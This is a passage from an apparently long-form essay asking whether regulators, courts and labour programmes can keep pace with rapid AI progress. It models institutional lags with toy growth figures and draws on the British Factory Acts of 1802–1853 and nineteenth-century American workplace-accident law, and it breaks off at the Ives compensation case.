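# Can oversight institutions keep pace with an economy changed quickly by AI?

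## Oversight lags and accelerating AI progress

Oversight institutions are public bodies that can find out about a harm and compel a change: legislatures, regulators, courts, inspectorates and the labour-market programmes that help people who lose their jobs. They work in stages. After people are harmed, an official body establishes that the harm is real, lawmakers or judges settle on a rule, and inspectors enforce it with penalties. In earlier periods of fast economic change, these stages took years, sometimes decades, and people bore the harm in the meantime. Whether the institutions can keep pace with an economy that artificial intelligence (AI) changes quickly therefore depends largely on how fast they can complete these stages. Even a sensible, well-drafted rule can fail if the thing it governs has changed by the time it takes effect.

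Some current AI rules already lag behind the technology. They apply the strictest risk management requirements to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and attributes such lags to the best systems improving significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

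### The four lags

Adjustment lag is the time between a change in the economy and an effective institutional response. It is the sum of four shorter lags. Recognition lag runs from the start of a harm to an official finding that the harm exists. Decision lag runs from that finding to a binding rule, ruling or programme. Enforcement lag runs from the binding rule until the staff, data and penalties that make people obey it are in place. Correction lag runs from the discovery of a defect in the rule to its repair.

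Suppose a supermarket opens in January and its lorries start using a narrow street past a school. In September, the council finds from a traffic survey that the street is dangerous, so the recognition lag is eight months. The council votes for a speed limit the following March, a decision lag of six months. Cameras go up that September, an enforcement lag of another six months. On their first day, the cameras show that the limit covers only one end of the street. The council extends it in December, a correction lag of three months. The whole adjustment takes 23 months. A quicker vote would have shortened the decision lag, but not the eight months before the council surveyed the traffic.

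*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. Observational lag is close to recognition lag, and institutional lag covers both decision and enforcement. Distributive lag is the time society takes to adjust who gains and who loses. The paper proposes measuring these lags with indicators such as reporting latency and institutional response time. It presents its argument as forward-looking because direct evidence on the spread of embodied AI is still thin.

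### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the general pattern "cultural lag" in 1922. Material conditions change first, and the laws, customs and policies that suited the old conditions persist. One of his examples was forests, which Americans kept clearing as if they were endless after the country had filled up and industrialised. Ogburn thought a broad conservation policy should have begun around the 1870s, but it began in earnest only after 1904, at least a quarter of a century late.

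The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected that claims of cultural lag present judgements about what should have changed as statements about a sequence in time. Most of the adjustment lag can be measured from the dates of official findings, statutes and enforcement budgets, so the objection applies mainly to recognition lag, where somebody has to decide when the harm began.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is hard for regulators to act earlier. Thierer (2018) quotes him in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, firms and households rely on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

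The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as then having to choose between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing. Writing laws in technology-neutral terms, so that they outlast any particular device, only partly solves the problem. Congress tried this in the Copyright Act of 1976, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes that the drafters had not foreseen.

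*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that draws on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but does not prevent effective oversight. Regulators did well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, since even a novel engine emits gases that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers build precautions into the equipment and competent organisations run it. Control often came late but then caught up. For example, tighter rules helped cut estimated annual American deaths from coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

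But catching up is good enough only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. The article also lists kinds of risk that regulators have handled badly, including technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description rather well.

### A century of change in a decade

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a gradual but accelerating takeoff, each generation of models improves recognisably on the last, and the generations arrive closer and closer together. Officials get warnings that they would not get in a sudden takeoff, but each warning leaves them less time to respond than the one before.

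*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how such compression affects decisions. It squeezes the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this version of history, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had had only twenty-four hours to decide.

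Faster progress is difficult to manage because people still think, talk and learn at their usual rate, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. If everything sped up tenfold, people included, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century keeps its normal length but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology changed at ten times the usual pace, a law that took five years to pass and enforce would span what used to be fifty years of technical change, roughly the time from the first atomic bomb to the commercial internet.

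Their case for this rests on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that once AI matches human researchers, the research effort it could supply would grow about 25-fold a year on current trends, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year while the stock of chips grows about 2.5-fold. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort. They raise that requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments, drug trials and scarce laboratory equipment. Even their conservative scenario produces a ten-million-fold rise. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

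The margin is wide, but it is in research effort, and the model has the least evidence for how that effort becomes finished technology, because no economy has ever had so much cognitive labour relative to everything else. The figures also assume that developers keep scaling and that nobody agrees to slow down.

Institutions do not have a firm date to prepare for, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The median in a survey one year earlier was 2060. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expect general human-level AI within one to four years. According to the study, yearly assessments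 will be too slow to inform decisions if important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. This is a recognition lag, because the official finding would describe last year's models.

### When progress would accelerate on its own

AI systems already help to write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this loop must be before AI progress would speed up with no growth in researchers, computing power or any other outside input. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed one:

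return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard) divided by the growth of the effort that goes into improving it. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and past models imply a value of about 6.5 for the last quantity. The middle quantity must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

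Nobody has measured the actual figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, below the threshold.

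The 9% estimate could be too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But it is also an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing, which puts it below the current effect, so the latest data point may deserve more weight than the earlier ones. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

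The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the same paper lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth across the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the rough 9% would already exceed. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold rises again. The calculation is stronger evidence that the loop is strengthening than that it is still weak enough to be safe.

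A result below the threshold means only that AI could not sustain the acceleration alone. Capabilities can still speed up because companies keep adding chips, data and staff. An acceleration might also be confined for a while to work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. It is less certain how much it would affect the rest of the economy, and experts dispute whether slow institutions will themselves hold back AI's effects.

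### How much changes during a lag

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If lorry traffic on the street by the school had doubled every year, it would have grown nearly fourfold over the council's 23 months and eightfold over a lag of three years.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes three quarters as long as the one before, the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5. After three years, the quantity has doubled almost five times, to about 28 times its starting value.

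| Length of the lag | Growth if every doubling takes 12 months | Growth if each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | about 5 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | about 28 times |
| 3½ years | about 11 times | about 150 times |

The columns are identical for the first year, so an institution that judges the pace by its early experience will badly underestimate later growth. Shortening the lag also matters more when growth accelerates. Cutting it from three years to two halves the growth in the steady case and reduces it more than fivefold in the accelerating one. Acceleration also affects the later stages of oversight more than the earlier ones. If the three years are divided into four lags of nine months each, the quantity grows by about 65% during the recognition lag but nearly fourfold during the correction lag.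 A defect that officials could have tolerated at the start of the process may no longer be tolerable by the end, because the technology will have changed so much.

This toy model breaks down if it runs for long. The shrinking intervals add up to 48 months, by which point the formula implies infinitely many doublings. Real processes hit limits well before that. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at until another part becomes the bottleneck.

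Measured AI progress has sped up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length doubled about every 197 days over the whole series and about every 131 days from 2023 on. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply it by roughly 48 and the faster rate by roughly 330. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on the update, expected the pace to ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on computation, because a large budget cannot grow tenfold as quickly as a small one. METR also has difficulty following the trend because its test suite contains relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do.

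None of these multiples measures harm, and their size depends on the metric. A tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to the Epoch index regardless of the starting level, so progress that looks explosive in task lengths can look steady in index points. Being able to handle tasks 28 times as long does not mean a model will injure 28 times as many people or put 28 times as many out of work. Harm depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. It may barely change while capability doubles several times, then rise sharply when the technology is put to a use that no rule covers.

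## Child labour in British textile mills, 1802–1853

In 1771 Richard Arkwright and his partners opened the first water-powered cotton spinning mill, at Cromford in Derbyshire. Early mills needed fast rivers, often far from any town, so many owners staffed them with children from parish workhouses. These parish apprentices received food, clothing and a bed but no wages. In a survey of British child labour, the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle quotes an estimate that they made up about a third of the workforce in country mills around 1784. Children had long worked on farms and in family workshops, but in the mills they had to keep pace with machines, commonly for 13 or 14 hours a day and sometimes all night.

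Local officials objected early. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, record that in 1784 the Manchester magistrates resolved to refuse apprenticeships at mills that worked children at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 the Manchester Board of Health, which local reformers had set up to fight epidemics, reported that long hours and night work were ruining children's health and proposed asking Parliament for a general system of factory laws.

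### Magistrates and informers, 1802–1833

Parliament first regulated child labour in the mills through the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act 1802. The Act limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to 12 hours' work a day and ended their night work by June 1804. Owners also had to provide lessons, a yearly suit of clothes and beds shared by no more than two. Justices of the peace, who were unpaid local magistrates, were to enforce the Act and appoint two visitors to inspect the mills. Fines ran from £2 to £5. The bill's sponsor, the mill owner Sir Robert Peel, said he had found gross mismanagement in his own factories and had no time to put it right himself.

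The 1802 Act passed easily because members of Parliament saw it as a piece of poor-law administration, and for the same reason its limits on hours covered only apprentices. But steam engines were already letting owners build mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. These "free" children cost nothing to house, and the limits did not apply to them. Owners could therefore escape most of the law by hiring free children instead of apprentices, which was becoming cheaper anyway. Some magistrates did visit the mills, but found that they had no authority over most of the children there.

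Even the duties that remained soon lapsed. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes how magistrates appointed fewer and fewer visitors and owners stopped registering their mills, though Peel kept registering his. She thinks the Act mattered mainly as a precedent, because later reformers could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions.

Robert Owen, who ran a large mill in Scotland, drafted a much stronger bill in 1815. It would have barred children under ten from all textile mills, limited everybody under 18 to ten and a half hours a day and created paid, qualified inspectors. Parliamentary committees heard evidence over several sessions, including from doctors who avoided saying whether a 14-hour day was bad for a child. The Act passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills. It set a minimum age of nine and a 12-hour day for those under 16, and it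 left enforcement to the magistrates, who had been failing at it for more than 16 years.

Parliament amended the law in 1825 and 1831. The amendments barred mill owners and their fathers and sons, and from 1831 their brothers, from hearing cases as magistrates, but also cut the time for lodging a complaint from three months to three weeks. From 1825, an employer was not liable for employing an underage child if a parent had declared the child old enough.

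The system depended on informers, who could claim half of any fine. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the informer had to be somebody who worked there. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1832 that a worker who testified against an employer could not find another job in the district. Many adult workers had their own reasons to keep quiet. In a sample of 70 Lancashire mills, adult workers, not the owners, employed about half of the workers under 18. A spinner might hire three children to join broken threads and send them outside one at a time. The machines could then run for an extra hour or more while the owner claimed that no child had worked beyond the legal hours.

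Competition discouraged owners from acting alone. One doctor described how a manufacturer with urgent orders cut five minutes from the dinner hour, and other mills copied him until the shorter break became standard. An owner who restored the full hour would have lost business to the rest. Some owners of larger mills therefore wanted a law to hold their smaller rivals to the same hours.

### Four inspectors and no birth certificates

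In 1833 a royal commission called the existing law "almost entirely inoperative". Campaigners wanted harsher punishments. Lord Ashley, who led them in Parliament, proposed prison for repeat offenders and manslaughter charges when unfenced machinery killed a worker. The commission instead took up a suggestion from manufacturers that government officers visit the mills regularly.

The *Factories Act 1833* stated that owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because no officer was specifically responsible for enforcing them. It created four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom, who could enter any working mill by day or night, question people under oath, make binding regulations and convict offenders themselves. The Act covered most textile mills with powered machinery. It banned work under the age of nine, except in silk mills, and night work under 18. Those under 18 could work at most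 12 hours a day. Younger children could work at most nine hours a day and 48 a week, and had to spend two hours a day at school. Parliament phased in the lower limit on hours over 30 months, until it covered everyone under 13.

Fines ranged from £1 to £20, and an inspector could waive them if the offence was not wilful. An owner could be fined only once a day for each type of offence, however many children were involved.

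These limits all depended on a child's age, which was hard to prove. England had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so the first children with birth certificates did not turn nine until 1846. Parents produced baptism papers of doubtful value and family Bible pages that had been altered. The Act relied instead on a surgeon's certificate that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old, but some of the certificates inspectors received were signed by dentists and cow-doctors. Some families sent an older child to the surgeon and used the certificate to get a younger one into the mill. One boy in Glasgow collected certificates from several doctors and sold them for a shilling or two each.

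Hutchins and Harrison show how the inspectors improvised. Robert Rickards, in Manchester, decided to accept certificates only from surgeons he had appointed. The Home Secretary at first refused to support him, then gave way, and the other inspectors copied the scheme. Rickards also had the surgeons keep duplicates and compare them with the children at work. The inspectors could do much less about schooling, because the Act required them to establish schools but provided no money. Leonard Horner, another inspector, found a class in a coal-hole, where the stoker heard lessons when he was not feeding the engine fire.

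### Relays

The 1833 Act limited each child's hours but let the mill run as long as the owner liked. Young people could work between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so an owner could spread a child's permitted hours across a 15-hour day by sending the child away and calling them back. An inspector who found a ten-year-old at a machine at seven in the evening could not tell whether she had worked four hours or twelve. Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that irregular shifts were almost impossible to check. Neighbours could see from the lit windows that a mill was running late, but not which children were inside.

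The Factory Act 1844 cut younger children's working day to about six and a half hours, with three hours of school, and required mills to keep age certificates and attendance registers. In return, it lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. It also extended the 12-hour limit to women. During the debates, the House of Commons voted for a ten-hour limit. A few days later, it rejected a 12-hour limit and then reversed its ten-hour decision by three votes.

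In 1847 the Ten Hours Act limited the working day for women and everyone under 18. It met little resistance, partly because trade was so poor that many mills could not find ten hours' work a day. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, explains that owners still avoided the limit by using relays. An Act of 1850 therefore required women and young people to work between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, so an inspector could detect a breach just by checking the time. But the new rule left out younger children, and owners could still use them in relays to help the men after the women had gone home, until Parliament closed that gap in 1853.

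### The length of the four lags

| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1771, first water-powered cotton mill | 1784, Manchester magistrates' resolution | 13 years |
| Decision | 1784 | 1802, first Act | 18 years |
| Enforcement | 1802 | about 1835, inspectors begin enforcing | 33 years |
| Correction | 1840, Horner's evidence on irregular shifts | 1853, last relay loophole closed | 13 years |

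The lags add up to 77 years. The first date is debatable, since children had worked long hours before there were mills. If only Parliament's own findings counted as recognition, most of the decision lag would become part of the recognition lag, and the total would stay about the same.

Enforcement took longest because Parliament relied on magistrates for three decades before agreeing to pay for inspectors, which Owen had proposed in 1815. Once it agreed, it had a working system in about two years. The inspectors started work within months of the 1833 Act, and *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) dates the start of real enforcement to just after a factory census in 1835.

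### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

The official returns suggest that the inspectors quickly and substantially reduced child labour. Tuttle reproduces figures that the economist S. J. Chapman compiled in 1904 from the inspectors' reports. Children under 13 made up 13.4% of mill workers in 1835 and 4.7% in 1838. The share was 4.6% in 1850, but rose to 8.8% in 1867 and 10.4% in 1869.

Nardinelli attributes the long decline in child labour mainly to economic change. Steam mills employed proportionately fewer children than water mills, and the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, reduced the need for child helpers. Fines were so low compared with the profits from child labour that they worked like a small tax.

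His argument is stronger for the whole century than for 1835 to 1838. In the inspectors' returns for all textiles, which he uses, children's share of the workforce fell from 15.9% in 1835 to 7.9% in 1838. He cautiously estimates that children were 14% of the workforce in steam mills and 21% in water mills, so if every water mill had switched to steam in those three years, the overall share would still have been about 14%. New spinning machines spread over decades. A fall that sudden looks more like a response to the inspectors, although some of it may have been only on paper, because an 11-year-old whom a surgeon had certified as 13 could work a longer day and would no longer have been counted as a child.

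Court records have not settled the matter. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that the inspectors had prosecuted offenders successfully between 1833 and 1855. Bartrip responded in *Success or failure?* (1985), and Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the inspectors' success in court in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). Peacock then asked in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985) whether the three of them shared a hidden consensus. A high conviction rate is ambiguous evidence because it covers only the offences that inspectors found and chose to take to court. Four men responsible for a whole country had good reason to pick cases they could win. Prosecution also did not always cost the owner much. The National Archives reproduces an inspectors' report from 1863 in which a Burnley employer escaped one of his summonses by paying costs, "in consideration of the state of trade".

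*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) tested the official numbers against the registers that the 1844 Act had forced mills to keep. Suitable records survive from two businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. The historians first used the school registers to list the children aged 8 to 12 working there in the week of the 1851 census. They then took the parents' names and addresses from the age certificates and looked for the same children in the census returns within five miles.

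They found 184 of the 208 children. The census listed 116 of them as cotton workers and nearly all the others as "scholar", so it missed slightly more than a third of these child workers. The census takers do not seem to have been at fault, since most of them recorded some mill children correctly. Parents tended to report older children's jobs and omit younger children's. Two sisters at the Strutt mills, Salome and Jemima Gaunt, were both nine, had started on the same day and earned the same wage, but only Salome's census entry mentioned the factory.

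About 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851, according to You and Tertzakian, who estimate the number by multiplying the census figure for cotton by one and a half. The inspectors had counted 56,000 in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children then stayed roughly stable until 1860. The historians conclude that the early Acts did not reduce children's factory employment immediately or effectively.

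The comparison with the inspectors' figures is weaker than the work on the census. Even before any correction, the census recorded about 48,000 children in textile trades, well above the inspectors' count for 1838. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between the sources, since the census counted occupations and the inspectors counted factory workers. The two businesses were also unusually large, and You and Tertzakian suggest that big firms had less reason to stop hiring children because they could more easily afford schools and shift systems.

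A law can also shorten children's hours without reducing the number of children employed. After 1833, the law allowed children of nine and over to work but shortened their day. An owner who obeyed it and wanted a child at the machine all day needed two half-timers instead of one full-time child, so a successful law could have raised the number of children in mills. The registers show many children still at work in 1851, but their legal day was about half as long as the day children had worked in the 1820s. The registers do not establish how often owners kept them longer than the law allowed.

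### Engels' pause

The mill children belonged to a working class whose pay had barely risen for decades. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) grew by 12%. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

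Allen argues that wages lagged at first because new machinery made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and owners saved and invested much of their gains. Wages caught up once the stock of capital had grown enough to match the technology.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both Allen's figures and his account of the period. He calculates that Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and that Allen's preferred cost-of-living index gives an 18% rise in wages. He also argues that living standards and labour's share of national income call for different price indices. Workers' living standards depended on the price of food and rent, but labour's share depends on the price of everything the economy produced, including cotton cloth,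 which was becoming much cheaper. Measured against this broader set of prices, wages nearly kept up with output. Crafts puts labour's share at 55.8% of national income in 1800 and 59.2% in 1840, whereas Allen has it falling to 49%. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

He thinks the puzzle is why output per worker grew so slowly, by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Population growth had meanwhile tripled to more than 1% a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by about a quarter.

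Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, give population an even larger role. The simplest version of their model is

log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of workforce

where α reflects how much production depends on land. Because land is fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before, and wages fall unless productivity rises to compensate. They estimate α from the Black Death, which killed so many people in 1348 that wages rose steeply for the survivors. Applied to the decades around 1800, the model attributes the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth. The pressure eased as coal and steam made production less dependent on land.

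Late factory laws play no part in any of these explanations for stagnant wages. Effective inspectors in 1802 would have shortened children's working days, but they would not have slowed population growth or built up capital any faster. They might even have made some families poorer for a time, since parents relied on their children's earnings. Wages began to rise soon after the inspectors became established, but each of the three accounts explains that rise without them. The delay in enforcement can be blamed for children's exhaustion, night work and lost schooling, but not for a generation's low pay.

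Some economists think Parliament also held wages back through the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until their repeal in 1846. Allen suspects that the laws were incidental. If those economists are right, Parliament hurt workers by taking too long to repeal a bad law.

National averages also do not show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, earned 276 pence a week in 1805 but only 75 pence by 1830, as power looms took over their trade. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The Factory Acts did not protect them, because inspectors had authority only over mills with powered machinery.

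## American workplace accidents and the courts, 1842–1917

For most of the nineteenth century, American factory inspectors were few and had little power, so injured workers depended mainly on their right to sue. Judges had made the rules for those suits, and the most influential rule came from a case about a railway switch.

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Railroad for $2 a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 his train ran off the track at a switch that another employee had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed his right hand. A passenger hurt in the same accident could have claimed damages, because an employer was liable for harm that its employees carelessly caused to strangers.

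In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that an employee hurt by a colleague's carelessness could not claim compensation from the employer as a stranger could. Farwell had a contract with the railway, and Shaw presumed that his wages already paid him for the ordinary risks of the job, including careless colleagues. Shaw also thought the rule would make work safer, because employees who depend on each other can watch each other, report misconduct and leave if the employer does nothing about it.

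Farwell's side objected that an engine driver cannot watch a switchman far down the line. Shaw answered that no court could draw a workable boundary between departments, since two men in one blacksmith's shop may work independently while men hundreds of feet apart work on the same rope. But he accepted that the driver might have had a claim against the owner of the track if a different company had owned the trains, even though Farwell would have been no better able to watch the switchman.

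Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* describes how judges almost everywhere adopted Shaw's rule. Historians have often called the rule a subsidy to young industries at workers' expense. Witt thinks this is only part of the explanation, because skilled men in the nineteenth century often controlled how they worked, and Americans admired them for taking responsibility for their work. By the 1900s managers were directing the details of production, and the rule had outlasted the conditions that made it plausible, much as Ogburn's theory of cultural lag would predict.

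### How a brakeman would lose his case

An injured worker first had to prove that the employer's negligence, or failure to take due care, had caused the injury. The employer could still escape liability with any one of three defences: that the worker had known of the danger and accepted it (assumption of risk), that a colleague had caused the accident (the fellow servant rule, which came from *Farwell*), or that the worker had been careless too (contributory negligence).

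Suppose a brakeman loses a hand in 1890 while joining two freight cars. He has to stand between them as they meet, guide an iron link into a socket and drop a pin through it. The socket is bent, and when he reported it, the yard foreman told him to carry on. The driver backs the train up too fast. The company's rules require brakemen to guide the link with a stick, but he uses his hand, as the whole crew does, because it is quicker.

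The bent socket is good evidence of the railway's negligence. But the brakeman's own complaint proves that he knew about it, and he went on working, so he assumed the risk. The driver is a fellow servant, so the railway is not liable for any negligence of his. Using a hand instead of the stick is contributory negligence. The railway can raise all three defenses, and any one of them would defeat the claim.

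He would also have trouble getting that far. His witnesses would be railway employees who could lose their jobs for testifying. A final decision could take up to four years, and lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings took 20% to 50%. If a jury would award him $3,000 and he had a one in ten chance of winning, his claim would be worth $300 on average, or $200 after a lawyer took a third. A man with no wages might reasonably accept $100 at once.

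Most claims ended in a settlement or no payment. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, report that 89% of fatal cases in a Minnesota study never went through the courts. In their seven samples of families who had lost a man at work, nearly all outside the railways, the share that received nothing from the employer ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois. The average payment, counting the families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings, while the dead man's future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings.

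The defences also affected settlements. Lawyers for one Virginia coal company recorded whether they thought the firm was liable for each accident. The company paid all 52 injured men whose cases worried the lawyers, but paid nothing to many of the other 80.

### Couplers and brakes

Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880–1970* (2001), compares the death rates of trainmen in America and Britain.

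| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| American, coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| British, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| British, coupling cars | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

At the 1889 death rate, about one American trainman in twelve would die at work within ten years. American railways carried mostly freight, and men had to go between moving cars to couple them and ride on the cars to work the brakes. Because traffic was thin and wages were high, companies also saved money on track and signals.

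By the late 1880s inventors had developed an automatic coupler and an air brake that worked on long freight trains. The new Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890, and they showed how dangerous coupling and braking were. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which made the new equipment compulsory. It was the first federal law intended mainly to make work safer. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and the commission later extended the deadline to August 1900.

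Deaths in coupling fell by 55% between 1889 and 1901, almost to the British level. More than half of that fall came before 1895, well ahead of the Act's first deadline. Railways had started fitting the equipment after 1888 because it also raised productivity, so the Act sped up a change already under way. The Act did little about other dangers. Between 1895 and 1901, the death rate from causes other than coupling and braking rose by about 60%. American trainmen died at twice the rate of British trainmen in 1889 and at more than three times their rate in 1901.

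The Act also had a gap. On 5 August 1900, days after the final deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand in Utah while trying to join an engine to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types did not fit together. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1902, partly because it thought "car" did not include an engine. Congress amended the Act in March 1903 to cover engines and mismatched couplers. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in December 1904.

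### Unions and employers turn against the lawsuit

Outside the railways, unions at first tried to make lawsuits easier to win by asking state legislatures for employers' liability acts, which limited one or more of the three defences. Seven states had such laws for general industry in 1900, and 23 had them by 1911 (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*). New York's unions proposed bills from 1881 onwards and won a weak act in 1902, but court decisions undid most of it within about a year.

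In Washington State, the courts changed the law before the legislature did. The legislature considered at least one liability bill in every session from 1895 to 1909 but passed none of those designed to weaken employers' defences. In 1902, the state's supreme court ruled that an employer who had broken the law by leaving a machine unguarded could not claim that the worker had assumed the risk. A 1905 decision went further and left the extent of employers' liability unclear. The court heard six workplace accident cases in 1904 and 35 in 1905. The rate for liability insurance at a new, well-equipped plant more than tripled, to $1.50 per $100 of payroll.

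Much of the extra money employers spent on insurance never reached injured workers. After Ohio widened employers' liability in 1910, payments to married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16%, while an insurance executive put the rise in premiums at 100% to 500%.

Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, supplied the best-known evidence against the system. Her team investigated all 526 industrial deaths in the Pittsburgh area over one year, as well as three months of injuries. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* summarises her findings. In 53% of the 235 cases in which a worker left survivors, the employer paid the family $100 or less. Employers commonly blamed about 95% of accidents on careless workers. Eastman judged that 30% of the accidents whose cause she could establish were solely the employer's fault, and that at most 44% were even partly the fault of the victim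 or a colleague. In the surveys that Fishback and Kantor collected, judgements of the share of accidents due to employers' negligence ranged from under 1% to 48%.

Because fault was so hard to settle, one solution was to compensate injured workers regardless of it. Several European countries had already introduced workers' compensation, under which an employer pays a fixed scale of benefits for every injury at work and the worker gives up the right to sue. American employers had tried to arrange something similar by private contract, but courts refused to enforce a promise not to sue that a worker had made before an accident, because they feared workers would sell their rights for too little. Shaw had presumed that workers silently agreed to bear the risk in return for wages, but later judges would not let them openly give up their claims in return for guaranteed benefits, so the arrangement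 now required legislation.

### *Ives* and the Triangle fire

New York's legislature set up a commission on employers' liability in 1909, with Eastman as a member, and passed two compensation laws in 1910. One was compulsory for especially dangerous jobs, and the other was voluntary for all other jobs. Earl Ives, a railway switchman, claimed compensation under the compulsory law, and the South Buffalo Railway challenged it.

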